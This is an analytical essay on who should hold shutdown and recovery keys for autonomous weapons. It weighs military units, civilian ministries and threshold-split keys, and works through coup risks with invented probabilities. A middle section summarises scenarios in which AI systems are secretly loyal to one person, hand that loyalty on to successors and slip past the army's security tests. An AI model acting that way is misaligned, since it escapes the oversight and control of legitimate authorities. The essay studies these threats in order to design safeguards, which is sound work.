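Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator and former Marine, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the memorandum. He listed the ability to terminate a weapon's operation as one of the existing safeguards and warned that a hasty revision could lead to friendly fire. He argued that an enemy might even manipulate a poorly tested weapon into killing civilians in an allied country so that the ally would close its bases to American forces. Soldiers can die from a failed shutdown as well as a wrongful one, so a unit has its own reasons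 to want a stop command that works.

### When the machine acts first

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new doctrine on how commanders choose targets, without announcing it. Bloomberg obtained the document, and NDTV carried its report. The doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a person initiating each action. A new chapter describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and its drafters thought the speed of war might require completely autonomous systems.

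A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This is compatible with the chapter if the official meant today's systems and the chapter concerns later ones. The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI and keeps commanders responsible for priorities, effects and timing in their areas. Bloomberg's report does not mention shutdown credentials.

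The keys would matter more under a doctrine that replaced what Enemark calls green-light control with red-light control. Without the key to abort an attack, the monitoring officer could do little except watch. That is a good argument for leaving this key with the unit, as long as the officer isn't monitoring so many weapons that he misses the one going wrong.

In a related debate in 2026, British defence officials were considering whether to drop the requirement that humans always choose targets, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), which cited the *Financial Times*. One official told the newspaper that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". Other NATO countries were debating similar changes. In Ukraine, AI-guided drones were increasingly choosing their own targets when Russian jamming cut off their operators.

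The British official was right to raise speed, since a force that waits for approval may lose to one that doesn't. But an enemy's lack of scruple doesn't justify making British weapons harder to stop. Requiring human approval also gives people a chance to stop an attack before it begins. If Britain drops that requirement, it will depend more heavily on officers who can intervene once an attack is under way, so ministers should decide who holds the shutdown credentials before they relax the rule. Even then, the jamming that makes autonomy attractive in Ukraine could also block a stop command.

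### Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command in a speech at Quantico, Virginia, on 30 September 2026. Peniston counted it as the American military's 12th combatant command in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (2026). A four-star officer would lead the command, which is meant to address a purchasing system that cannot keep pace with technology, according to Oliverio's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). Each armed service will also set up a component command (Myers and Tucker, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

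The timetable is short. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, described a memo of 30 November from the two men running the project, Owen West and Max Strasiser. They set these dates:

- 4 December 2026 for sending guidance to the forces and directing the services on career fields for robotics
- 31 December 2026 for consulting Congress about the command's powers
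- 7 January 2027 for nominating a commander
- 1 October 2027 for reaching initial operational capability

Creating a combatant command requires legislation. West and Strasiser wrote that if Congress does not pass it, the defence secretary can delegate the powers he already has. Vincent's account of the memo does not cover who will hold shutdown or recovery credentials.

The command's approved mission is largely to build and sustain unmanned weapons in great numbers. If its role goes no further, regional commanders would presumably use the weapons and hold the keys for stopping them, while the new command handled software and recovery. US Special Operations Command already works somewhat like this, since it trains and equips units that normally fight under a regional commander. This division would help in the case of boat 17, because the squadron could stop its own boat at once but could not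 quietly reload the software and send it out again.

Directive 3000.09 makes the services and Special Operations Command responsible for designing and testing autonomous weapons, and combatant commanders responsible for using them. Hegseth wants the new command to have "service-like authorities", so it might design and test the weapons as well as fight with them. One headquarters could then hold every kind of key. Its specialists would understand the software and could quickly repair a fault that Army and Navy weapons shared. But Hegseth also wants the command to speed the adoption of drones, and its officers would be deciding whether those drones were too faulty to use.

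A single store of keys would also be a tempting target. Suppose an enemy has a 1% chance each year of breaking into any one store. With a central store, the enemy has a 1% chance of getting the keys to every weapon. With five separate stores, each covering a fifth of the weapons, the chance of at least one break-in rises to about 5% (1 − 0.99⁵), but a typical break-in exposes only that fifth. The average loss is the same, while the chance of losing everything in one year falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 billion (0.01⁵) if the stores are independent. They would not be independent if all five ran the same software, but the services' component commands would still be a sensible place to keep separate keys.

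### When the unit cannot be trusted to stop

The squadron may be the last to admit that boat 17 has gone wrong, because stopping the boat removes some of the squadron's protection and invites an inquiry. The officer with the key may also have ordered the attack that ought to stop. Sometimes the squadron will be unable to act. An intruder who reached the boat through the control room may have disabled the console as well, or a missile may have destroyed the building.

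The people closest to a fight also misread it sometimes, and some of the best evidence comes from Work's own paper for CNAS. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. Work blames cognitive overload among the ship's commanders, who were facing gunboats and what they took to be hostile aircraft near a commercial air route. He also cites an analysis of the war in Afghanistan in which mistaken identification accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that American forces caused. Human operators made most of those mistakes. Work concludes that better automation could help. But the same evidence weakens the argument for local custody, because the lookout on the troopship might have mistaken fishing gear for explosives.

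Defenders of military custody can reply that the squadron is only one part of the armed forces. A higher commander can hold a second copy of the credential, much as range safety officers can destroy a missile that another team has launched. Inspectors can test the stop command before the boats sail and investigate if it fails. Work's principles would require an investigation of any unintended attack on noncombatants, covering possible causes from faulty design to hacking.

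The American military has also shown restraint. After the 1991 Gulf War it developed a small flying weapon, the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, to hunt for missile launchers. The tests succeeded, but Pentagon leaders never put it into service because they thought the risk of unintended attacks was too high. They made that decision outside battle, however, and a commander whose troops are under fire may find restraint harder.

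A higher commander can help only if he learns of the problem. In the earlier invented example, a second, independent holder cut the chance of a failed shutdown from 10% to 1%. But suppose the squadron also fails to report the emergency in half of the cases where it fails to act. The higher commander can do nothing in those cases and fails to stop the boat in a tenth of the others, so the boat keeps going in 5.5% of emergencies (0.1 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1)). The navy could close much of this gap by sending the boats' position reports straight to the higher headquarters instead of through the squadron.

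Senior officers may also be under pressure to keep weapons running. Hegseth signed a memo on 28 September 2026 about approvals for counter-drone equipment, which does not concern shutdown keys but gives some idea of the Pentagon's priorities. Commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment, and anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The services may not repeat a safety review of the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. If the navy applied similar rules to its patrol boats, an officer would have to give written reasons for stopping them but not for letting them run.

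Inspectors might do better with the narrower power to refuse to certify boat 17 for return to service. They would have days to decide and would not interfere in a battle, and the squadron would still be able to stop the boat. But their careers would need to be independent of the commanders whose boats they kept in port.

Outsiders can't easily judge how well such internal checks work. A 2019 Congressional Research Service report, cited by Human Rights Watch (2023), found no weapon known to have gone through the senior review under Directive 3000.09. In January 2023 a Pentagon official refused to tell campaigners whether any had done so since. The reviews may have taken place in secret, or every weapon may have qualified for an exemption. Either way, the public has no evidence that the process has ever stopped a dangerous weapon.

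Even honest inspectors and attentive superiors can do little about an unlawful order from the most senior commander of the armed forces, such as an order to keep the boats firing, because every officer who holds a key is his subordinate.

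## The case for giving the keys to a civilian ministry

If every officer with a key answers to the same commander, a government that fears he may give an unlawful order needs a key holder outside the armed forces. The usual candidate is a civilian ministry, meaning either the civilian side of the defence ministry or another department under a civilian minister. The case for it starts from the old problem that an army strong enough to protect a country is also strong enough to take it over.

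### Huntington and Feaver

In *The Soldier and the State* (1957), the American political scientist Samuel Huntington proposed that civilians decide what the armed forces are for and when they fight, but leave military matters to officers, who in return follow their own professional standards and stay out of politics. He called this objective control. He contrasted it with subjective control, in which a party, a class or a branch of government dominates the army by making it share that group's politics.

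Like mission command, this bargain would let the squadron decide what to do about boat 17 and the minister decide on a ceasefire. But the minister might not need a key to stop the fleet, because a professional navy would carry out the order. Samuel Finer, a British political scientist, doubted that professionalism was enough, arguing in 1962 that professional officers sometimes seize power because they believe they serve the nation rather than the government of the day.

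Peter Feaver's *Armed Servants* (2003) relies less on the character of officers. It compares civilians to an employer whose staff know more about the work and may have different goals. Officers "shirk" when they do what they prefer instead of what civilians asked, for example by stalling. In Feaver's view, civilians have a right to be wrong, so a general who thinks the minister is making a mistake may argue but must then obey. Civilians secure that obedience by monitoring officers and punishing those who shirk.

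Suppose the government agrees to a ceasefire and the minister orders all 40 boats to stop at midnight. The fleet commander expects the enemy to use the pause to lay mines, and he thinks about leaving the boats on patrol. In a simplified version of Feaver's reasoning, with a term added for the key, he obeys if

(1 − s) × b < p × c

Here b is what he gains by keeping the boats out, s is the chance that the ministry stops them without his help, p is the chance that the minister punishes him, and c is what he would lose if punished.

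Without a ministry key, s is zero. Suppose the commander gains 10 by disobeying (b) and loses 30 if he is punished (c), but the chance of punishment (p) is only 25% because popular admirals are hard to dismiss. His expected loss is 7.5, which is less than his gain, so he keeps the boats out. A ministry key that works 80% of the time (s = 0.8) cuts his expected gain to 2, so he obeys. These numbers are invented, and few officers decide whether to obey by weighing expected gains and losses.

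Even with a key, the ministry needs its own way of seeing where the boats are. If it notices only half of all violations, the key stops the boats 40% of the time and the chance of punishment falls to 12.5%. The commander then expects to gain 6 and lose 3.75, so he disobeys again.

### What a key adds to an order

On 23 February 1981, Lieutenant Colonel Antonio Tejero and about 200 Civil Guards took the Spanish cabinet and parliament hostage, while General Jaime Milans del Bosch sent tanks into the streets of Valencia. Junior ministers and senior officials formed a stand-in government under Francisco Laína, the director of state security. They could give orders but had no way to stop the tanks. King Juan Carlos telephoned the regional commanders and then went on television in uniform to defend the constitution. The coup collapsed because most of the army listened to him.

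If the tanks had been autonomous and controlled by Milans del Bosch, the king would have had no crews to win over. With a shutdown key, Laína's officials could have stopped the tanks without persuading anyone. But the defence minister was one of the hostages, so the law would have had to specify in advance who could order the use of the key in his place.

A civilian ministry's key would have to work without the cooperation of the general commanding the weapons. It would need a receiver he couldn't disconnect and a communications link he didn't control. The ministry would also need a veto over new software, so that nobody could use an update to delete its key.

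### Fewer people to refuse

In May 1989 the Chinese leadership wanted Major General Xu Qinxian to lead the 38th Army into Beijing against demonstrators. He refused, and other officers led his army into the city instead. A court martial later sentenced him to five years in prison.

Refusals are more likely to stop a plot that needs many people. Suppose a coup requires 30 commanders, each with a 10% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them take part is about 4% (0.9³⁰). If the plotters replace most of the troops with autonomous weapons and need only three commanders, that chance rises to 73% (0.9³).

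Real coups can succeed even when some officers refuse to take part, and officers don't decide independently. Naunihal Singh, who interviewed participants in Ghana's coups for *Seizing Power* (2014), argues that officers mostly try to end up on the same side as everyone else. Plotters therefore try to make success look inevitable. An early refusal by one respected officer may lead the others to desert the plot. Without such a refusal, they may all go along with a coup that few of them wanted.

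*Automating the Kill Chain*, an essay on military robotics, opens with an imagined soldier who has spent weeks alone in a foxhole. When a small drone spots the enemy, he sends in bomber drones and autonomous gun platforms. If one exhausted soldier could launch such an attack alone, a disloyal officer might launch one against a parliament.

Autonomous weapons still depend on people who could refuse to help. Crews fuel and arm the patrol boats, and engineers keep them running. A plotter would need some of these people to cooperate, although they might not know what the boats were about to do. The case for a ministry key will get stronger as machines take over these jobs too.

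### Four coups with military AI

*AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), a report from Forethought, describes how such a plot might work. Forethought is a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. The report assumes AI far more capable than what existed at publication: systems that outperform the best human experts at designing weapons, planning and hacking, and that control robots able to replace soldiers completely. Plotters would not need every robot, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. These scenarios concern a future army, since a weapon such as an autonomous patrol boat could not arrest members of parliament.

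In one scenario, an army buys robots in a hurry during a crisis. The head of state, who is also the commander-in-chief, insists that the robots obey him. Their developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first. He later gives an illegal order, the robots comply, and he uses them to take power. A ministry with a key could stop the robots after the order but before they secured the capital, provided the head of state had not already taken control of the ministry.

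In a different plot, the chief executive of an AI company replaces the staff with AI systems that obey only him. He has them build successors that are secretly loyal to him, and each generation passes this loyalty on to the next. Eventually these systems design weapons for the army, and the weapons pass the army's security tests because the testers have much weaker AI than the company. In a variant, the director of a government AI project orders combat robots to surround the White House, and military leaders cannot countermand the order.

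A ministry key might be most useful here, because the plotter is outside the ministry and the weapons' own software cannot be trusted. Forethought recommends a remote off-switch that people control, hard-coded so that it does not depend on a neural network behaving as intended. It doesn't say which people should control it. The ministry would be wise to buy the switch and the weapon from different suppliers, because an AI system that had designed both could make the switch useless.

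In the hacking scenario, a small group has far better AI than anyone else and uses it to search the army's weapons for weaknesses. If hurried designers have reused the same software across many weapons, a few flaws may expose most of the arsenal. The hackers disable some weapons and use the others to impose martial law. A ministry could shut down the captured weapons if its key still worked. But the hackers would have a strong reason to steal that key first, since they could use it to disable the weapons they couldn't capture.

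Plotters might also build their own weapons. In Forethought's example, a company automates its factories and builds general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break up the company, the chief executive has the robots make an army of tiny drones to attack officials and patrol the capital. The ministry would have no key to these drones. Forethought wants the government to closely oversee any factory that could quickly switch to making weapons. In this case, that oversight would be a better use of the ministry's staff than holding keys.

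The key also doesn't help against a coup that still relies on soldiers, because it can't shut them down. In another of the report's scenarios, officers hack an AI system that advises the armed forces and use it to tell everyone at once that the coup has broad military support and has already happened, and soldiers stand aside.

### When the minister is part of the plot

In Forethought's example of hacking, the plotter is the president. A president who can dismiss the minister holding the key may be able to choose when the weapons stop.

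South Korea's President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on 3 December 2024 on the advice of his defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, a retired general. Troops entered the National Assembly, but lawmakers still met and voted 190 to 0 to end martial law. The Constitutional Court, which removed Yoon from office in April 2025, attributed this partly to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly. If autonomous weapons had replaced those soldiers and the defence ministry had held a shutdown key, Kim would have controlled it, and he wanted the operation to succeed. Giving the key to the interior ministry might not have helped, since prosecutors later charged the interior minister too.

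Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, broadly supports arming democracies with AI. But in *The Adolescence of Technology* he also warns of "democratic governments turning [fully autonomous weapons] against their own people to seize power". He is thinking of swarms of millions or billions of drones controlled by very powerful AI. His main worry is that these weapons need so few people to operate them, leaving too few "fingers on the button", that a government could get around the safeguards democracies have against using their armed forces at home.

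Amodei's remedy only partly supports giving the keys to a ministry, because he suggests that oversight may have to involve branches of government other than the executive, and a ministry is part of the executive. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he makes more specific proposals: a legal review panel or the courts could be given an "off switch", developers could train the weapons to respond to legitimate oversight, or both. He would also ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons, including by the police. The ban would give a key holder a simple test, since any such weapon attacking people at home would have to be stopped, but a court would need a judge on duty to apply it in time.

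Amodei also has a commercial interest in how governments treat AI. The Decoder reported that critics accused Anthropic of stoking fears to limit competition, while others pointed to its $200 million Pentagon contract. His interest is a reason to examine his argument closely, but it doesn't affect whether a drone army would refuse an order. Amodei also names AI companies among the possible abusers and says their governance needs scrutiny.

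Defenders of a ministry key can propose giving the ministry a key in addition to the squadron's own, which is a better reply than trusting the minister. Either holder could stop the weapons alone, so a plotter would have to win over or disable both. In South Korea, an officer who disliked his orders could still have used the squadron's key, whatever Kim did with the ministry's. A second key also raises the risk of wrongful shutdown. Forethought goes further and argues that no single person should control enough military AI to stage a coup.

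A government could also give the ministry's key to a career official with a fixed term, whom the minister could not dismiss for refusing to cooperate. This would help guard against a corrupt minister. But voters, who can remove a minister at an election, would have no direct way to remove an official who stopped the fleet for bad reasons.

### Staffing the desk

Emergencies can happen at any hour, so each desk must be staffed around the clock. A year has 8,760 hours, and a civil servant who works 37 hours a week for 44 weeks covers 1,628 of them. Each desk therefore needs between five and six people, and two desks need 11. Employing 11 people is a small expense for a country that can afford 40 armed boats.

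Finding people with the right skills is harder, though civilians have done comparable work. In August 2008, range safety staff at Wallops in Virginia, a site run by NASA, the American civilian space agency, destroyed a rocket 27 seconds after launch because it had veered off course. They could act so quickly because they were trained and had clear limits to enforce. Ministry staff might also have to judge whether a weapon was pursuing a fishing boat or a disguised attacker, a decision the Wallops staff did not face.

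A ministry's duty officer would need similar limits. The officer could stop any boat that left its area without permission, or stop the whole fleet when the cabinet declared a ceasefire. Judging individual targets would take experience that few officials have, and most of the information would come from the navy, which could leave out whatever it didn't want the ministry to see.

The ministry might hire retired naval officers, who would understand the boats, but some of them would have served with the admirals they were now supposed to check. Officials with no military background might be more independent in theory, but they might defer more in practice, because someone who doesn't understand a radar display will find it hard to overrule an admiral who does. The ministry could hire from both groups and have the duty officers rehearse with the squadron. In some exercises, the correct response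 should be to refuse the navy's advice.

### A key that can only stop

A ministry cannot use a stop command to make a weapon do what the government wants. If the navy refuses to send the boats to protect a port, the ministry's key can only keep them in harbour. Feaver's idea of shirking also covers this kind of disobedience, and the only remedies are older ones, such as replacing the admiral with one who will obey.

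This limit also makes it safer to give the ministry a key. A minister who tried to seize power with it could stop the 40 boats but not use them. For this reason, the key should not be able to release the weapons or assign them new targets. That would make the ministry a second commander of the weapons, when its role is to restrain the military.

Even a key that can only stop weapons is dangerous when each side controls different weapons. Suppose coup plotters control half the army's robots and the government controls the other half. A disloyal minister could help the coup by shutting down the government's robots and leaving the others running.

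If the squadron holds the recovery credential, its engineers could also reverse the ministry's shutdown by restarting the boats. To prevent this, the ministry would need to share control over restarts. It could then keep a working fleet in port for weeks, a far greater power than interrupting one dangerous operation. A legislature could limit that power by making every ministry shutdown expire after, say, 48 hours unless a court or a parliamentary committee extended it.

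### The price of coup-proofing

Rulers have often protected themselves against their own armies, and the results give some idea of the harm divided control can do. In a 1999 study of Iraq, Syria and Saudi Arabia, James Quinlivan described the usual methods of coup-proofing. Rulers put relatives or members of their own sect in important commands, build a second armed force to balance the regular army, and set several security agencies to watch the officers and one another.

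Caitlin Talmadge's *The Dictator's Army* (2015) examines what such measures do in battle. When Iraq invaded Iran in 1980, Saddam Hussein had promoted officers for loyalty, restricted their training and kept many decisions in Baghdad. His army was well equipped but coordinated its attacks poorly and reacted slowly. After Iran captured the Faw peninsula in 1986, Saddam loosened some of these controls, especially for the Republican Guard. Iraqi units then fought better and retook Faw in 1988. Iraq also had chemical weapons and an exhausted opponent, so looser control was not the only reason. But comparing the same army under the same ruler is more informative than comparing a dictatorship's army with a democracy's.

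In a 2011 statistical study of wars between states from 1967 to 1999, Ulrich Pilster and Tobias Böhmelt similarly found that armies with more coup-proofing than their opponents tended to do worse in battle. This fits Talmadge's account, although rulers who fear coups may have weak armies for other reasons, such as poverty or ethnic conflict.

The damage in these cases came from everyday practices, such as promoting the wrong officers and making them wait for permission. A ministry key that stays in a safe until an emergency would not change who commands the squadron or how it trains. A rule that the ministry must renew the boats' permission every six hours would be closer to Saddam's system. The evidence on coup-proofing therefore counts more against short expiring authorisations than against a stop command.

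Even a key that nobody uses may affect how officers plan. An admiral who thinks the ministry might stop the autonomous boats by mistake could keep a crewed ship nearby for every important task. That would cost money, but it would be sensible anyway, because the boats might also fail on their own. The greater danger is that officers would hide information from the key holder, as they might from a hostile security agency.

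Introducing the key could itself provoke a coup attempt. In *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020), the political scientist Erica De Bruin found that forces built to counterbalance the army make coup attempts less likely to succeed, but that creating a new one can provoke an attempt, because officers resent a rival that threatens their status and budget. A few officials with a stop command are less of a rival than a second army. Still, a government would do better to install the key when it first buys the weapons than during a quarrel with its generals.

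### Party control in China

People outside the officer corps can control an army without being democratic. China's People's Liberation Army is the armed wing of the Communist Party and takes its orders from the party's Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. The state commission of the same name normally has the same members. The defence ministry does not command the troops and mostly deals with foreign armed forces. Giving that ministry a key would do little to restrain the army unless the party wanted it restrained.

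Party control extends down to individual units, where a political commissar shares authority with the military commander and a party committee makes the important decisions. If China gave commissars the shutdown credentials for its autonomous weapons, each unit would have a key holder whose career did not depend on winning the battle, but whose job was to keep the army loyal to the party. Huntington called such an arrangement subjective control.

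A commissar with a key could stop a mutinous officer from using the weapons against the party. He could also stop a boat that was attacking fishermen by mistake, as effectively as a democratic ministry could. He would differ from the ministry when the party itself gave the unlawful order. In 1989 the party's leaders sent the army into Beijing, and a professional soldier refused to lead it. A shutdown key in the leaders' hands would have protected none of the demonstrators, because the leaders had given the order.

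## The case for dividing the keys among several holders

A key held only by the ministry or only by the navy is no protection if the minister or admiral in charge of it joins the plot. Dividing the keys avoids having to trust either of them completely, because no single body could then command the fleet, stop it and send it back to sea without help from another.

Forethought suggests two ways to apply its rule that no individual should control enough military AI to stage a coup. An army could keep its normal hierarchy and put each junior officer in charge of a small group of weapons, so that a general could command many weapons only through many officers. Or the weapons could act as one large group, and several senior officials would have to approve the orders it receives. Bigger changes to its objectives would need more approvals, and a court might be able to veto unlawful orders.

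For the 40 patrol boats, the first method might give four lieutenants the keys to ten boats each. A disloyal admiral would need all four to get the whole fleet, and any of them could refuse, but ten boats might be enough for his plan. The second method applies to all 40 boats, but signatures must be collected before the fleet can do anything new.

Forethought calls these rules preliminary. They also concern orders to use weapons, which should be hard to give. Fewer people should have to agree to an order to stop a weapon that is killing fishermen.

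### Splitting a secret

Physical locks are a clumsy way to require several people to act together. Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, begins with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that any six of them can open but no five can. Each group of five needs a different lock that none of its members can open. There are 462 such groups, so the cabinet needs 462 locks, and each scientist has to carry 252 keys.

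Shamir, a cryptographer then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, replaced the locks with a line on a graph. The secret is the height at which the line crosses the vertical axis, and each holder gets a different point elsewhere on the line. Two points determine a line, so any two holders can work out the secret. Lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height, so one holder alone learns nothing about the secret.

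Ordinary whole numbers would spoil this slightly. If the secret is S, the slope is a, and the second holder's share is S + 2a = 13, he can tell that S is odd. Shamir therefore used arithmetic that wraps around like a clock. Take a clock with 11 hours numbered 0 to 10, a secret of 7 and a slope of 3:

q(x) = 7 + 3x (mod 11)

The shares for holders 1, 2 and 3 are 10, 2 and 5. By combining their shares, holders 1 and 3 can see that the line goes from 10 to 5 in two steps, which on this clock is a rise of 6, or 3 per step. They subtract 3 from 10 to get the secret, 7. Holder 1 alone knows only that S + a = 10 and can't rule out any of the 11 possible secrets, because each fits exactly one slope. A real system would replace 11 with a prime number dozens of digits long.

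If three holders must agree, the designer uses a curve that takes three points to determine. In general, a threshold scheme in which any k of n holders can act uses a polynomial of degree k − 1.

A scheme can also give some people more shares than others. In Shamir's example, a company needs three shares to sign a cheque. The president has three, each vice-president two and every other executive one, so the president can sign alone. A navy should be wary of this, because an admiral who obtained three shares because of seniority could meet a three-share requirement without anyone else's agreement.

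### Where the shares meet

In Shamir's example of a company, a machine combines the shares, rebuilds the key, signs the cheque and destroys its copy. For a moment the whole key is in one place, and whoever controls the machine might keep it. In newer schemes, each holder's device produces part of a signature, and the parts combine "without ever reconstructing the keys", according to ICMC's *Threshold Cryptography* (2026), a summary of a conference talk.

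The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is collecting such schemes. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) requires their output to be interchangeable with that of an ordinary single-key method. A boat could then check a joint order exactly as it checks one from a single console, and would not need an update when a new official took over a share. NIST scheduled 24 preview talks for September and October 2026, so the collection is at an early stage.

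Joint signing is fast enough for small computers. *Information-Theoretic Threshold Designated-Verifier Digital Signatures for Resource-Constrained Devices* (Wright, Abadi and Puthoor, 2026) describes schemes in which several controllers jointly sign instructions to a drone fleet. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer, the slowest tests took about a quarter of a second for each signer and two seconds for each recipient. No amount of computing power would help an attacker who held one share too few. But the drones must carry secret data, loaded beforehand, to check the signatures, and the keys typically work only once or for a limited time, so a drone boat that spent weeks at sea could run out of usable keys.

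A simpler design has each holder sign separately and lets the boat count the signatures. *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* (2026) distinguishes establishing who approved an order from establishing whether enough people did. Some firms that guard cryptocurrency have a central program check each approver's signature and then sign the transaction with a master key. Whoever controls that program could ignore the approvers. The navy would do better to have the boat's separate stop receiver count the signatures and record who signed. However, replacing a holder would mean updating 40 boats.

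### Two out of three

Suppose the navy, the ministry and an independent inspectorate each hold a key. If each holder is available with probability p, and they act independently, the chance that at least k of n are available is

P = Σ C(n,i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n

where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i holders from n. The same formula gives the chance of a wrongful shutdown if p is instead the chance that someone misuses or steals a given key.

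The numbers in this example are invented. Each holder is reachable and willing to act in 90% of emergencies, and each key has a 1% chance of misuse in a year. If stopping the boats takes two of the three keys, the chance of stopping them in an emergency is 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 + 0.9³ = 0.972.

| Holders who must agree | Chance of stopping in an emergency | Chance of a wrongful shutdown in a year |
|---|---|---|
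| 1 of 3 | 99.9% | 2.97% |
| 2 of 3 | 97.2% | 0.03% |
| 3 of 3 | 72.9% | 0.0001% |
| 3 of 5 | 99.1% | 0.001% |

Requiring two of three holders to agree, rather than one, makes a wrongful shutdown about 100 times less likely, and the stop still works in most emergencies. If all three must agree, the stop fails in more than a quarter of emergencies. Requiring three of five holders does better than two of three on both measures, but staffing five desks around the clock takes 27 people, compared with 17 for three desks, based on the working hours assumed for the ministry's duty officers.

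A rule that requires every holder's key can fail simply because one holder loses theirs. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research, the main scholarly society for cryptographers, held an online election in which three trustees each had part of the key needed to count the votes. The count required all three parts, so that no two trustees could collude. Moti Yung, a trustee who had co-written some of the early research on threshold cryptography, lost his part, and nobody could ever read the result, as Schneier (2025) explains in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. The association decided to vote again with a two-of-three rule, and Turner, writing for the news site Digit, reported that it also promised clearer written procedures for trustees. A navy that can't stop boat 17 because a key is missing would not get a second attempt.

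### What the holders have in common

The percentages in the table depend on the holders failing separately, and three offices of the same government have a good deal in common.

If all the holders' orders pass through one network that is down 5% of the time, a two-of-three rule stops the boats in 92.3% of emergencies (0.95 × 0.972). Adding more holders cannot raise that above 95%, so a second radio route would help more than a fourth holder. The holders may also rely on the same information. If the navy supplies the only picture of where the boats are and what they are attacking, one misleading display could lead all three holders to believe that nothing is wrong.

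The holders' dependence on the same politician is harder to fix. Suppose the head of government can dismiss all three holders, and each year there is a 0.5% chance that he or she orders them to stop the fleet for corrupt reasons and they obey. With a rule that two of the three must agree to a shutdown, this raises the yearly chance of a wrongful one from 0.03% to about 0.53%, almost 18 times as high. The inspectorate counts as a separate holder only if the head of government can't appoint and dismiss its chief at will.

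Thieves can also steal several keys at once. If the three offices keep their keys, or backup copies, in the same vault, and thieves have a 1% chance of getting into it, the chance of a wrongful shutdown is at least 1%, as bad as with a single holder. Separate vaults don't help much if every office uses the same model of key card and that model has a flaw.

The table overstates the risk of two officials independently misusing their keys, because they would also have to pick the same command on the same night. This is so unlikely that almost any wrongful shutdown under a two-holder rule would come from collusion or a shared cause. Money is therefore likely to do more good if spent on keeping the holders independent of each other than on adding another one.

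### One to stop a boat, two to stop the fleet, three to restore it

The right number of holders depends on which mistake is worse. For each command, let e be the number of times a year that someone needs it, F the harm if it is not carried out, and W the harm if someone sends it wrongly. If A is the chance that enough holders are available and M the yearly chance of misuse, the expected harm in a year is

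L = e × F × (1 − A) + W × M

The next table applies this to three holders, again with invented values for e, F and W. One unit of harm is the loss of one boat's patrol for one night.

| Command | e | F | W | L with 1 of 3 | L with 2 of 3 | L with 3 of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop one boat | 0.1 | 100 | 1 | **0.04** | 0.28 | 2.71 |
| Stop the fleet | 0.001 | 1,000 | 500 | 14.85 | **0.18** | 0.27 |
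| Restore or reprogram | 1 | 1 | 10,000 | 297 | 3.01 | **0.28** |

The number of holders who should have to approve a command rises from one to two to three, mainly because a wrongful command does much more harm at each step. Any single key holder should be able to stop one boat, but when a command needs three signatures, a working boat can usually wait in port while officials get the third.

Requiring two holders to stop the fleet is only slightly better than requiring three. Three becomes better if the harm from a wrongful shutdown is set above about 820 units instead of at 500, and a country that depended on the boats to prevent an invasion might well set it that high. The case against letting one holder stop the fleet alone is much stronger than the case for two over three.

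When boat 17 malfunctions one night, the watch officer in the control room can stop it without asking anyone. The ministry's duty officer can also stop it if the squadron won't. If two more boats start chasing trawlers, the navy needs either the ministry or the inspectorate to agree before it stops all 40 boats. After engineers find the fault and correct the software, all three key holders must approve the new version before the boats sail again.

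This design needs a few more rules to work. A single holder could get round the two-holder rule by stopping the boats one at a time, so each key card should be able to sign no more than, say, two stops a day without a second holder. Releasing a boat that was stopped by mistake, and whose software is untouched, shouldn't require every signature; two might be enough. Changing the list of holders or the thresholds must count as reprogramming. Otherwise two holders could vote to exclude the third and then change whatever they liked.

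Requiring all three holders for a recovery also repeats the cryptographers' mistake, because losing one key would leave the boats in port for good, or at least until someone opened every hull. The navy could avoid this by adding two holders who take part only in recovery and requiring any three of the five. With the same invented figures, the expected harm from recovery falls from 0.28 to 0.11. Recovery is slow, so the extra holders would not need to be on duty all night.

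### Judges and legislators

The two extra shares could go to people outside the executive. Amodei has suggested that courts might hold an off switch for weapons. Forethought would want legislative committees and courts to help oversee a country's AI development if it were centralised in one project.

Judges already approve some secret government work at short notice. In the United States, a special court of 11 judges reviews requests for intelligence surveillance. In an emergency the attorney general can authorise surveillance immediately, but must apply to the court within seven days. A similar rule could let the navy and the ministry stop the fleet at once and have a judge review the decision within a week. The judge could also hold a share of the recovery key and refuse to sign until lawyers had reviewed the new targeting software.

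But a judge who helped send boat 17 back to sea could hardly preside over a case about the people it then killed, so courts that hold shares would have to assign any such trial to other judges.

A German law of 2005 offers a different kind of precedent, for legislatures. It requires the consent of the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, for armed deployments abroad, and the Bundestag may withdraw that consent. A withdrawal takes effect only if German soldiers obey it. If the Bundestag held a share of the shutdown key for a fleet of autonomous boats, it could carry out its decision with the help of just one other holder and would not need a commander to act.

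A parliament can't vote on every software update, so a small committee or an official it appoints would have to hold its share. If the governing party alone chose the holder, the share would do little to check the government. Choosing a holder acceptable to the opposition would help, although that holder might be tempted to withhold a signature to embarrass ministers. Elections could also leave the share without a holder, since a committee may cease to exist when parliament dissolves.

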